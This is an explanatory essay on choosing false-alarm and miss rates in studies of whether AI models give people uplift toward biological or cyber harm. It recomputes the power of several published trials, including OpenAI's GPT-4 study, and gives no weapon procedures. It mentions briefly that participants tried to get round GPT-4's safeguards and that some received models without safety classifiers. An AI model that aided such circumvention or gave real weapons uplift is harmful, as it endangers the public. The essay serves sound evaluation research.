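# Choosing error rates for studies of AI misuse when a missed danger could be catastrophic

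## What are the two error rates, and where do 5 percent and 20 percent come from?

An uplift study measures whether access to an AI model makes people better at a harmful task, such as building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, or arms. One arm works with the model and the other with what people already have, usually the internet. If the first arm does better, the difference is the uplift.

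The design and its statistical conventions come from medicine and psychology. A researcher planning such a trial conventionally accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect that does not exist (a false alarm) and a 20 percent chance of failing to detect one that does (a miss). Taken at face value, these rates imply that a false alarm is four times as serious as a miss. Neither rate was chosen with weapons in mind. The 5 percent goes back to a 1925 handbook for research workers, and the 20 percent to a psychologist writing in 1965.

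### What an uplift study decides

Researchers use the word "uplift" in more than one sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for trials that measure how AI access affects human performance, lists several. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in performance, while the UK AI Safety Institute uses the word for what bad actors could do with a model. Misuse testing needs the narrower sense. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. The comparison with conventional tools matters because a model can recite alarming facts that a user could already find in a good library.

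Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so researchers substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. They also have trouble keeping participants in the internet-only arm from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that these participants may turn to commercial AI tools after hours, especially when the study pays bonuses for good results. Such cheating narrows the gap between the arms and makes a miss more likely.

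Developers have made promises that depend on this sort of evidence. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic has promised to identify whether a model would "significantly help" individuals deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A finding of uplift can lead a developer to hold a model back, add safeguards or run more tests, while a finding of no uplift can clear the model for release. A statistical error can therefore lead to the wrong decision about a product.

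Some researchers would rather not treat these studies as tests that give a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports on a laboratory study too small to yield statistically significant results, and recommends that future work focus on how uplift occurs. That is sensible advice for a young field, but it does not help much once a developer cites a null result as grounds for release, because readers then need to know how often a study of that size would have missed the danger.

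### An invented trial

Suppose a trial has 75 people in each arm. Each participant either completes or fails a task that is a harmless stand-in for one step of dangerous laboratory work. Among people like the participants, the true success rate is 12 percent with the internet alone and 27 percent with the model, though nobody running the trial knows this. The model adds 15 percentage points, or multiplies the success rate by 2.25.

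The researchers start from a null hypothesis, a claim they keep unless the data are strong enough evidence against it. In most uplift studies, the null hypothesis is that the model gives no uplift. They then compute a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one they observed if the null hypothesis were true. If 9 of the 75 people without the model succeed and 15 of the 75 with it, the p-value is about 0.09. This means that a model that gives no uplift would produce a gap at least this large by luck in about 9 trials out of 100. A researcher using a threshold of 0.05 must report no statistically significant uplift, even though two thirds more people succeeded with the model.

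The p-value of 0.09 is the probability of the data if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the model is harmless. The probability of the null hypothesis given the data also depends on how plausible uplift was before the trial began. Cohen's *Things I Have Learned (So Far)* (1990) lists confusing the two among the standard mistakes.

The test here is one-sided, so only a gap in the model's favour counts against the null hypothesis. A two-sided test could also reject it if the model made people worse at the task. Cohen (1969), in the handbook *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, thought one-sided tests appropriate only in the uncommon case where the investigator would do the same thing whether the effect was zero or negative. Uplift testing looks like such a case, since a model that hinders would-be attackers and a model that has no effect on them call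 for the same decision. At the 5 percent level, the one-sided test misses the uplift in the invented trial 24 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a two-sided test.

The 24 percent comes from a short calculation. Statisticians write α (alpha) for the false-alarm rate, which the researchers choose in advance, and β (beta) for the miss rate. Power is 1 minus β, the probability that the study detects an effect of a stated size. With 75 people per arm, the observed gap will vary from one run of the trial to the next, and its typical variation, the standard error, is

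√(0.12 × 0.88 / 75 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 75) ≈ 0.0635,

or about 6.4 percentage points. If results scatter in a bell curve (the normal approximation, a little rough with so few successes but good enough for illustration), a one-sided test at α = 0.05 needs an observed gap of at least 1.645 standard errors, which is 10.4 points. The true gap of 15 points lies 2.36 standard errors above zero and so only 0.72 standard errors above that bar. A bell curve centred on 15 points has about 24 percent of its area below 10.4, and in those runs the study reports nothing.

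Moving the bar changes both errors at once.

| False-alarm rate (α) | Observed gap needed, in percentage points | Miss rate (β) if the true uplift is 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 16.4 | 59% |
| 0.01 | 14.8 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 24% |
| 0.10 | 8.1 | 14% |
| 0.20 | 5.3 | 6% |

At α = 0.005 the bar sits above the true uplift. The model more than doubles the success rate, and the trial must still get lucky to notice. At α = 0.20 the trial rarely misses, but it will accuse one harmless model in five. (A common variant of the formula, which pools the two arms when setting the bar, gives miss rates of 25, 60 and 7 percent where the table has 24, 59 and 6, so nothing turns on the choice.)

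With the number of participants fixed, the researchers cannot lower both error rates at once. They could make them equal, at about 12 percent each. Missing this uplift only 5 percent of the time would mean accepting false alarms 24 percent of the time, roughly the reverse of the usual arrangement. Lowering both rates requires more information. With 146 people per arm, both fall to 5 percent, but that takes nearly twice as many recruits. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so each further gain takes more recruits than the last. Cleaner measurement also helps, because noise reduces a study's power. Cohen lists observational carelessness and dirty test tubes among the sources of noise.

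### Power to detect what?

The figures in the last column of the table hold only for a true uplift of 15 points. With α still at 0.05, the same trial would miss the uplift half the time if the model raised success from 12 to 22 percent, and would almost never miss it if the model raised success from 12 to 60 percent. A statement like "the study had 80 percent power" is therefore incomplete without the effect size, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* accordingly recommends that developers be clear about what an uplift experiment did and did not have the power to show.

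The effect to name is the smallest effect of concern, the least uplift that would change a decision about releasing or safeguarding the model. Researchers have often taken the expected effect from earlier publications. The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* says these figures tend to be too high, because journals favour striking results, and recommends choosing the smallest effect that anyone would care about. In a vocabulary study, for instance, a gain of half a word may be too small to be of interest. The choice is harder and matters more in misuse studies. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect of safety concern. If that is the right threshold, and 12 percent of people succeed unaided, the invented trial is more than large enough. If an increase of ten percentage points would already be alarming, the trial has only about an even chance of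 detecting it. Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about how many more capable people the world can tolerate, which statistics cannot settle.

This also affects what can be concluded from a null result. Failing to find uplift does not by itself show that there is none, and Cohen calls that inference invalid unless power is high. To draw a valid conclusion, the investigator names an effect small enough to be negligible for the purpose at hand, recruits enough people to detect an effect of that size with high probability, and, if the study finds nothing, concludes that the true effect is no larger. The risk of being wrong in that conclusion is β. For anyone who wants reassurance from an uplift study, β is therefore the error rate to look at first, and α is of little help in judging how far to trust a finding of no uplift.

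### Fisher's 5 percent

The English statistician Ronald Fisher worked on agricultural experiments, which might help a farmer choose a fertiliser. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), he observed that a result from a bell curve falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from the centre, in either direction, one time in 20. He found it "convenient" to call deviations beyond that point significant. He did not weigh the consequences of error, and he seems to have found that point convenient largely because 1.96 is nearly 2.

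The harm Fisher feared from a false alarm was modest: a wasted follow-up. He wrote that under his criterion, chance alone would lead an investigator to follow up a negative result only about once in 22 trials (22 rather than 20 because he had rounded the limit to two standard deviations). He also knew that studies with too little data would miss small effects, and he added that lowering the standard of significance would not cure this. A lower standard does catch more real effects, as the table shows, but it adds no information and also produces more false alarms, which is presumably what he had in mind.

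Fisher's method did not include a miss rate. His alternative to "no effect" was an effect of any size, and power, which is one minus the miss rate, can only be calculated for a specific size.

### Neyman and Pearson leave the balance open

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson doubted that any test based on probability could by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They proposed instead to reject the hypothesis when some measured quantity passes a limit, accept it otherwise, and choose the rule so that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong." Such a rule has two error rates, because it can reject a true hypothesis (a false alarm) or accept a false one (a miss). They noted that it is easy to make the false-alarm rate as low as one likes by rejecting less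 often. It takes more skill to find, among the rules with a given false-alarm rate, those that reject often enough when the hypothesis is false.

They set no standard value for either rate. They illustrated the choice with Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, the danger that released criminals pose to the community, and current ethical views about punishment. Mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but they wrote that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator."

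So under the theory behind today's tests, researchers should consider the consequences of errors before choosing error rates. A laboratory that applies 5 and 20 percent to every study has skipped that step. The long-run justification also fits uplift testing a little poorly, because there are few comparable decisions and a single error could be very bad. But Neyman and Pearson's instruction to weigh the errors does not depend on having many trials.

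### Cohen's 20 percent

For decades, most psychologists used Fisher's 5 percent and ignored Neyman and Pearson's second error. Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, calculated the power of the studies in the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. Their average power to detect a medium-sized effect, one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye, was 0.48. Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) compares this to the chance of a coin landing heads. A friend of his from graduate school ran studies with 20 people per group, which had power of about one in three, and used their failures to find an effect to reject a branch of psychoanalytic theory.

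In 1965 Cohen proposed a default of 80 percent power, which he restated in the later editions of his handbook, for use when the investigator "has no other basis" for setting a value. He supposed that most behavioural scientists regard a false claim as worse than a missed effect, and he put the ratio at roughly four to one. Multiplying the 5 percent rate for false claims by four gives a 20 percent rate for missed effects, which is equivalent to 80 percent power. He called the figure arbitrary but reasonable and offered it "with the hope that it will be ignored" by anyone whose subject gave grounds for a different one. His sample-size tables run up to 99 percent power, partly so that investigators could choose equal error rates.

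In the *Primer* he defended the same number differently. Power much below 80 percent would carry too great a risk of a miss, and power much above it would require a sample "likely to exceed the investigator's resources." Here the four-to-one ratio is a by-product. One justification rests on how bad the errors are and the other on the sample sizes psychologists could manage, so the two could lead to different figures in another field.

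Cohen also used the ratio to work out how a study's design weighs the two errors. An investigator who sets α at 0.001 and ends up with power of 0.10 is treating a false alarm as 900 times as serious as a miss, whether or not they meant to. The average psychology study of 1960 had a ratio of about ten to one, so four to one gave misses more weight. In the invented trial, the ratio is nearly five to one at α = 0.05 and about 117 to one at α = 0.005. It reverses only at α = 0.20, where a miss counts as about three times as serious as a false alarm. These ratios are crude because they ignore how probable uplift was to begin with, which a proper weighing of the two errors has to include.

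Clinical trials typically aim for the default of 80 percent power, according to *How big a sample do I need?*, but actual power in psychology hardly changed. Cohen cites a review by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer of 54 articles from 1984, of which two mentioned power and none estimated it. Seven of the studies aimed to show that there was no effect and took a non-significant result as confirmation. Their median power to detect a medium effect was 25 percent. The same mistake is a concern in misuse testing, where the hoped-for result is also no effect.

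Arslan and Zenker (2024), in *Cohen's Convention, the Seriousness of Errors, and the Body of Knowledge*, argue that Cohen unintentionally helped make strongly uneven error rates so accepted across behavioural science that equal rates now look unconventional. They grant that the default can seem reasonable to an individual researcher, but they think it is unreasonable for a whole field because published effect sizes are so unlikely to replicate. They also say that Cohen's readers confuse an explanation of the 20 percent miss rate with a justification for it. Limited resources explain why researchers settled on that rate, but they don't show that it is good enough.

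That last point also applies to uplift studies, which are expensive and hard to recruit for. A developer may be unable to find more than 75 people per arm. That difficulty is understandable, but readers can still decline to treat the study's null result as reassuring.

### Does the case for fearing false alarms carry over?

Cohen said that treating false alarms as worse than misses fits the conventional scientific view, but he did not argue the point at length. Scientists' likely reasons for this view apply differently to studies of misuse.

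Basic science tolerates more misses than false findings partly because a miss changes little. If a psychologist fails to detect a real effect, another may find it ten years later. A false finding, however, gets into textbooks and leads students to pursue research that goes nowhere. In uplift studies, the consequences are nearly reversed. A developer that takes a null result as evidence that the model is safe releases it, so people who want to misuse it will have had access before a later study finds the uplift. A false alarm leads to further tests or added safeguards, which the developer can remove if the alarm proves wrong.

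The investigator in Cohen's handbook typically wants to reject the null hypothesis, because positive results get published, and a strict α protects science against that bias. A company testing its own product would presumably prefer to find no uplift. A strict α makes that result easier to report, because it raises the evidence needed to declare an effect. Any rule meant to guard against the company's preference should therefore limit the miss rate.

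A third reason holds up better, which is that false alarms pile up when a field tests many ideas and most of them are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, studies with the conventional error rates will confirm 80 true ones and 45 false ones, so more than a third of the discoveries will be mistaken. If most models give no meaningful uplift on most harmful tasks, most alarms about them will be false, and developers and regulators may stop listening. How much weight this reason deserves depends on how common uplift is, which may change as models improve.

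False alarms can also do direct harm by delaying useful products and restricting biologists with legitimate questions. Vaccaro and colleagues still argue that a miss is the worse error here, and that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter α of 0.005 for novel causal claims, citing Benjamin and colleagues (2018). The framework covers all kinds of trials, including those where uplift is a selling point, and a company claiming that its model makes programmers faster should have to meet a high standard. It also names low power as a threat to a study's conclusions. But if a trial of a harmful task uses the same α without a larger sample, it has a 59 percent chance of missing a model that more than doubles people's success (top row of the table). Restoring even Cohen's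 80 percent power at that α would take 158 people per arm.

Cohen also wrote that the behavioural scientist cannot put a dollar value on each kind of error, whereas an industrial quality-control engineer using the same statistics can. A developer deciding whether to release a model is doing something much closer to the engineer's job, but has to put a dollar value on a catastrophe nobody has yet seen.

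## How often would the trials done so far have missed real uplift?

The trials done so far would often have missed real uplift unless it was large. If a model had doubled the odds of success, the biggest laboratory trial so far, from February 2026, would have missed the effect about two times in three. Two smaller studies could have detected only enormous effects. A fourth study, of computer-based tasks, found a large effect with only 57 people, so small samples do not explain every null result.

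### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals and equipment but no instructions. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group and gave the other group models without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests.

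The main outcome was whether a person completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Because the people with LLMs did slightly worse (one-sided p = 0.76), no sensible choice of α would have led to a finding of uplift. How reassuring this result is depends on the trial's miss rate.

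From pilot work, the trial's researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet arm and 40.4 percent of the LLM arm would finish. With about 75 people per arm and a one-sided test at α = 0.05, those rates give 90 percent power, or a 10 percent chance of a miss. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast lower rates of 12 and 27 percent, the same as in the invented trial above. If they had been right, the miss rate would have been about 24 percent.

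Both sets of expectations were too high. After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the internet arm's 6.6 percent success rate. They expressed uplift as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) in the two arms. With 6.6 percent succeeding in the internet arm, an odds ratio of 2 means that 12.3 percent succeed with the model, and an odds ratio of 3 means that 17.4 percent do. They estimated the power at about 36 percent for an odds ratio of 2 and 73 percent for an odds ratio of 3, so the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds about 64 percent of the time and a tripling about 27 percent of the time.

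Even those miss rates look too low. The researchers had planned to use a test based on the bell curve, but so few people succeeded that they switched to Fisher's exact test, which is stricter when successes are rare. They made the switch before learning who was in which arm. Repeating the calculation with the exact test gives miss rates of about 76 and 41 percent. With five successes in the internet arm, the result would have been significant only if at least 13 people in the LLM arm had succeeded.

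### How low success rates hide uplift

The researchers enrolled 153 people, slightly more than the 150 or so that their power calculation required. The trial lost power because so few participants succeeded. The table uses the bell-curve formula and a one-sided α of 0.05 to show how a trial with 75 people per arm would perform if the model exactly doubled the success rate.

| Success with internet only | Success with the model | Gap, in percentage points | Standard error, in percentage points | Miss rate |
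|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | 37.6% | 18.8 | 7.2 | 17% |
| 12.0% (forecast) | 24.0% | 12.0 | 6.2 | 39% |
| 6.6% (observed) | 13.2% | 6.6 | 4.8 | 61% |

The model doubles the baseline rate in every row, but doubling a lower rate produces a smaller gap, and chance variation shrinks more slowly than the gap does. From the top row to the bottom, the gap falls by about two thirds and the standard error by only one third. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent with 90 percent power would take roughly 350 people per arm. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle to a trial of that size than money. According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, the scarce resource for such trials is talented staff, especially people who can handle operations.

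Success was rare partly because a participant had to pass all three tasks. The planners had assumed that 53 percent of the internet arm would manage the cell culture, and 55 percent did. They had also assumed that 58.5 percent would manage the DNA assembly and 42 percent the virus production, but only 18 and 12 percent did, less than a third of the assumed rates. The planners expected AI to help most with DNA assembly, but the models often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents for that task. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions also counted as failures, which lowered the success rates in both arms.

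### Power after the fact, and what the interval adds

Power calculations made after the results are known deserve some suspicion. The worst kind assumes that the true effect equals the observed one and calculates how likely the study was to detect it. This only restates the p-value, so every clearly non-significant result appears underpowered. Here the observed effect was slightly negative, so the method would give a power of about 2 percent. That figure doesn't measure the study's chance of detecting a positive effect, which was the concern.

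Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing odds ratios of 2 and 3 instead of the one they observed. But they estimated the baseline from five successes, so the true baseline could easily be anywhere from 3 to 14 percent. Under the bell-curve formula, the chance of missing a doubling of the odds is about 80 percent if the baseline is 3 percent and about 49 percent if it is 14 percent, a range that a single figure for power doesn't show.

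A confidence interval is more useful at this stage because it shows which effects are compatible with the data. The success rate in the LLM arm was 0.79 times the rate in the internet arm, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. LLMs could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half.

The forecasters had expected LLMs to multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27 percent divided by 12), and the planners had assumed 2.15. Both figures lie inside the trial's interval for the multiplier, so the trial doesn't show that either was wrong. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed. They also overestimated the gap in percentage points, since they expected 15 and the interval for the difference ends at 6.9.

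The interval does exclude very large effects. A fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of an effect of safety concern, is well outside it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The trial should reassure someone whose smallest effect of concern is a fivefold increase, at least about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it offers very little reassurance to someone who would worry about a doubling.

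### What the other measurements add

The main outcome used only a small part of the data the researchers recorded. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also used a Bayesian model to combine the results of all five tasks in the trial (the three core tasks, a warm-up in handling liquids and a final measurement task). The model begins with a loose assumption about plausible effects and updates it with the data. It uses results from tasks that many people passed to make the estimates for tasks that few people passed more precise.

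On this analysis, LLMs raise success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The probability that they help at all is 85.5 percent. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

Pooling mainly changes the direction of the estimate, which leaned slightly against uplift in the main result and leans towards it in the pooled data. It does much less to rule out danger. The upper end of the interval for a typical task is 2.62, coincidentally the same as before, and a doubling is still possible on either estimate. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than one they had committed to in advance.

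They then divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The LLM arm was ahead at all but one of the 22 steps, the last step of the DNA assembly. An early lead tends to carry through, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than leading in 21 of 22 independent comparisons. A regression that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further.

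The step data are valuable because they show how far people got before failing, and nearly everyone failed. A pass-or-fail outcome treats a person who never started the same as one who failed at the last step. A determined attacker may have more than eight weeks, so help that gets someone most of the way could matter even if it produced no extra successes within the trial.

Cell culture, the core task that most people could do, gave the clearest sign of uplift. In the LLM arm 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent in the internet arm, and the LLM arm's successes came about six days sooner on average. The p-value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, so a researcher would have reported uplift on this task with α set at 0.10 but not at 0.05.

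### Two much smaller studies

The early studies had even smaller samples. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams play attackers and write plans, and experts scored how likely each plan was to work on a nine-point scale. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the study had 15 three-person teams across four scenarios, and in each scenario one team had a first chatbot and another had a second. Teams with the first chatbot scored 0.12 points higher than teams with the internet alone (p = 0.87), and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

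Only four teams used each chatbot. If four other teams had only the internet, a one-sided comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the chatbot's effect only if it raised scores by about two standard deviations, enough to lift an average team above nearly all of the unaided ones. The same comparison would miss a medium effect by Cohen's standard about 84 percent of the time.

The teams also differed greatly in ability, which adds noise. Partway through, the researchers added a team with long experience of language models, and Walsh reports that it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding ordinary teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. No team wrote a plan that the experts thought likely to work. As in the later laboratory trial, nearly everyone scored at the bottom of the scale, where a chatbot's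 help is hard to detect.

Walsh points out that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. That is true, but for the second chatbot the significant finding would have been that AI made the plans worse. The study is poor evidence of whether there was uplift. A larger one might have found uplift, or given firmer evidence that there was little to find.

The pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gave ten volunteers from the staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people using ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five using the internet alone. The success rate was three times as high with ChatGPT, but a one-sided exact test gives a p-value of 0.26. If the true rates were 20 and 60 percent, a trial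 of this size would miss the difference 86 percent of the time. Even if ChatGPT raised the success rate from 20 to 100 percent, the trial would miss the difference about a quarter of the time.

The gap narrowed after a second attempt. Four of the five people with ChatGPT had then succeeded, compared with three of the five without it by the paper's count (though its description of the second attempts implies a total of two). Staff gave hints to people who were stuck, which may have helped the internet-only group catch up. The paper says the task was too easy to separate the two groups well, and recommends tasks that few or no people can complete without AI.

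The larger trial illustrates why that recommendation needs a limit. If almost nobody can finish a task even with AI, the trial can detect a model that makes novices competent, but it will usually miss one that doubles their small chance of success. A better task is one that few people can do unaided but many could do with good help. Finding such a task takes larger-scale pilot testing, as Hong and colleagues suggest.

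### A large effect in a modest sample

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also studied novices using models from 2025, but its participants worked at a computer. They answered difficult biology questions or wrote code for biological problems, sometimes for many hours. Among the 57 participants, the odds ratio was 4.16 in favour of those with LLMs (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is close to the high end of the laboratory trial's interval.

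In the study by Zhang and colleagues, LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The researchers describe the novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The effect is still big, and it appeared in seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology exercise in which everyone received the key scientific paper, so LLMs could no longer help by finding it.

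So few people were enough because the effect was large and because some participants were measured repeatedly. Ten participants each answered many questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. If the 57 people had each answered a single question, and the true rates were 5 and 17 percent, the study would have missed the effect more than half the time. Repeated tasks are much harder to arrange in a laboratory, where one attempt can take weeks.

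If LLMs had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16 in the laboratory trial as well, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 23 percent, and the exact test would have had about an 85 percent chance of detecting the increase. Low power is therefore probably not the whole explanation for the null result. LLMs in mid-2025 very likely helped novices less with laboratory work than with on-screen tasks.

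The difference may arise because novices can often pass on the model's answer in on-screen tasks but have to do laboratory work by hand. In Zhang's on-screen study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

The trial may also have missed some uplift because of how people used the models. Forty percent of the LLM arm never uploaded a picture to a model, though Hong and colleagues found no sign that those who used LLMs more did better at cell culture. If people with more practice would have got more out of the same models, the trial underestimated what the models could do, and recruiting more beginners would not have corrected that. The miss rate doesn't include this kind of error, because it covers only chance variation in the sample. GovAI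 adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI in the real world.

### How "no significant difference" was reported and read

Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered and say that the low success rates make the main result less informative. Yet in their abstract they conclude from "no significant difference" that LLMs "did not substantially increase" completion, which is a stronger claim. The interval for the main outcome includes more than a doubling of the success rate, which would surely be substantial.

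Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, did better in its public summary. It explained that with about 76 people per group and 6 percent succeeding, one or two lucky participants could change the result, and it claimed only "some confidence" that there was no large effect. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and worked on the trial, wrote that AI showed signs of helping at individual steps but had no significant effect on completing all three core tasks, and that this surprised many experts. A reader could easily conclude that the trial had refuted the multiplier the experts predicted.

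By September 2026, a review article, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), had covered the result. The review mentions the modest gains in intermediate progress, but it introduces the controlled studies as having found "limited evidence" that general-purpose models substantially increased threat-related capability beyond what the internet already allowed. That description is fair, but readers could easily take it to mean that the effect itself is limited, which a trial that misses a doubling of the odds most of the time cannot show.

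The RAND study's result changed more as it was reported. The study found that the chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the quality of written plans. Walsh reports that on publication the RAND researchers concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and suggests that this may overstate their results. He says much the same of a study that OpenAI published that January. The news site DailyAI reported that plans made with an LLM were "marginally less viable", which treats a difference well within the range of chance as a finding. It also quoted Mouton's warning that later models might be able to do what these could not.

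That warning applies to every study here, since all of them tested models from 2025 or earlier. METR calls the laboratory result a snapshot of mid-2025. People who repeat such a result often leave out its date and its interval.

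## Do corrections for many tests and strict decision rules hide uplift?

Corrections for many tests and strict decision rules can both hide uplift. Researchers who test many outcomes usually demand stronger evidence on each one, and a developer may also require several positive results before concluding that there is uplift. Both practices reduce false alarms but increase misses. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, whether the difference in total accuracy counted as significant depended on whether the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Amazon used a stricter rule in 2026 and still found uplift for one of four kinds of weapon.

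### Why many tests produce false alarms

A single test at α = 0.05 has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the model is harmless. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* gives the chance of at least one false alarm in N independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^N. For 50 tests, this is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent, and on average two or three would be false alarms. If the tests overlap, for instance because the same people took all of them, false alarms tend to cluster, so the chance of at least one is lower even though the average number stays the same.

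The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. If α is 0.05, the threshold for each test is 0.01 with five tests and 0.001 with 50. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent.

The table shows how much these corrections and rules reduce the chance of detecting uplift in a study with 25 people in each group. The calculations use the bell-curve formula and one-sided tests. By Cohen's standards, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is large and one of 0.5 is medium.

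| Tests sharing the 5 percent | α for each test | Chance of at least one false alarm if uncorrected (independent tests) | Miss rate per test after correction, effect of 0.8 | Miss rate per test after correction, effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 12% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.025 | 10% | 19% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 40% | 40% | 79% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 92% | 60% | 91% |

With 50 tests, the correction raises the chance of missing a large effect from 12 to 60 percent. Bringing it back to 12 percent would take about 57 people per group instead of 25.

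Whether a study needs a correction for multiple tests depends on how its readers will use the results. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European medicines regulator, explains that extra tests affect the conclusion only when someone can choose the most favourable of several results.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

The best-known dispute over a correction in this field concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024). The study tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each cohort had only the internet and half also had GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. The experts used a research version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students used the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get round its safeguards, so their results probably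 understate what the model could do.

Each person completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult people found it. On a ten-point scale, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Mean completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. There was no clear benefit in innovation, time taken or perceived difficulty.

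OpenAI ran one-sided tests for every measure, task and cohort and applied the Bonferroni correction. None of the differences was significant, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It does not state how many tests it counted. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts would make 50 tests, which would put the significance threshold at 0.001. At that threshold, the chance of missing a large effect on any one task would be 60 percent, or nearer 66 percent with the t-test that OpenAI used, which allows for small samples. If the model helped on several tasks, the chance of missing the effect on all of them would be lower.

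OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and so made no adjustment. It gives no p-value there and does not make clear whether it means experts, students or both. Walsh reports that "the results" would have been significant without the correction, which is a broader claim than the one in the footnote.

Even so, the footnote undermines the words "at most". If the footnote refers to the experts, their observed gain must have been at least 0.47 standard deviations, because a smaller gap between groups of 25 would not be significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval would then extend to at least one standard deviation, which is a large effect. OpenAI lists the sample size as a limitation and says that the study could detect only very large effects. It could have recruited more people, but it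 wanted to limit how many learned about creating biological threats by taking part.

The researchers also acknowledged that in evaluations of model risk, misses are "potentially much more costly" than false alarms, and that common statistical methods aim mainly to prevent false alarms. They still used such a method, but disclosed how it had affected the result.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI should not have applied the correction. In his view, it guards against a scientist trying many comparisons and reporting the one that worked, but here the obvious question from the start was whether access to the model made people more accurate.

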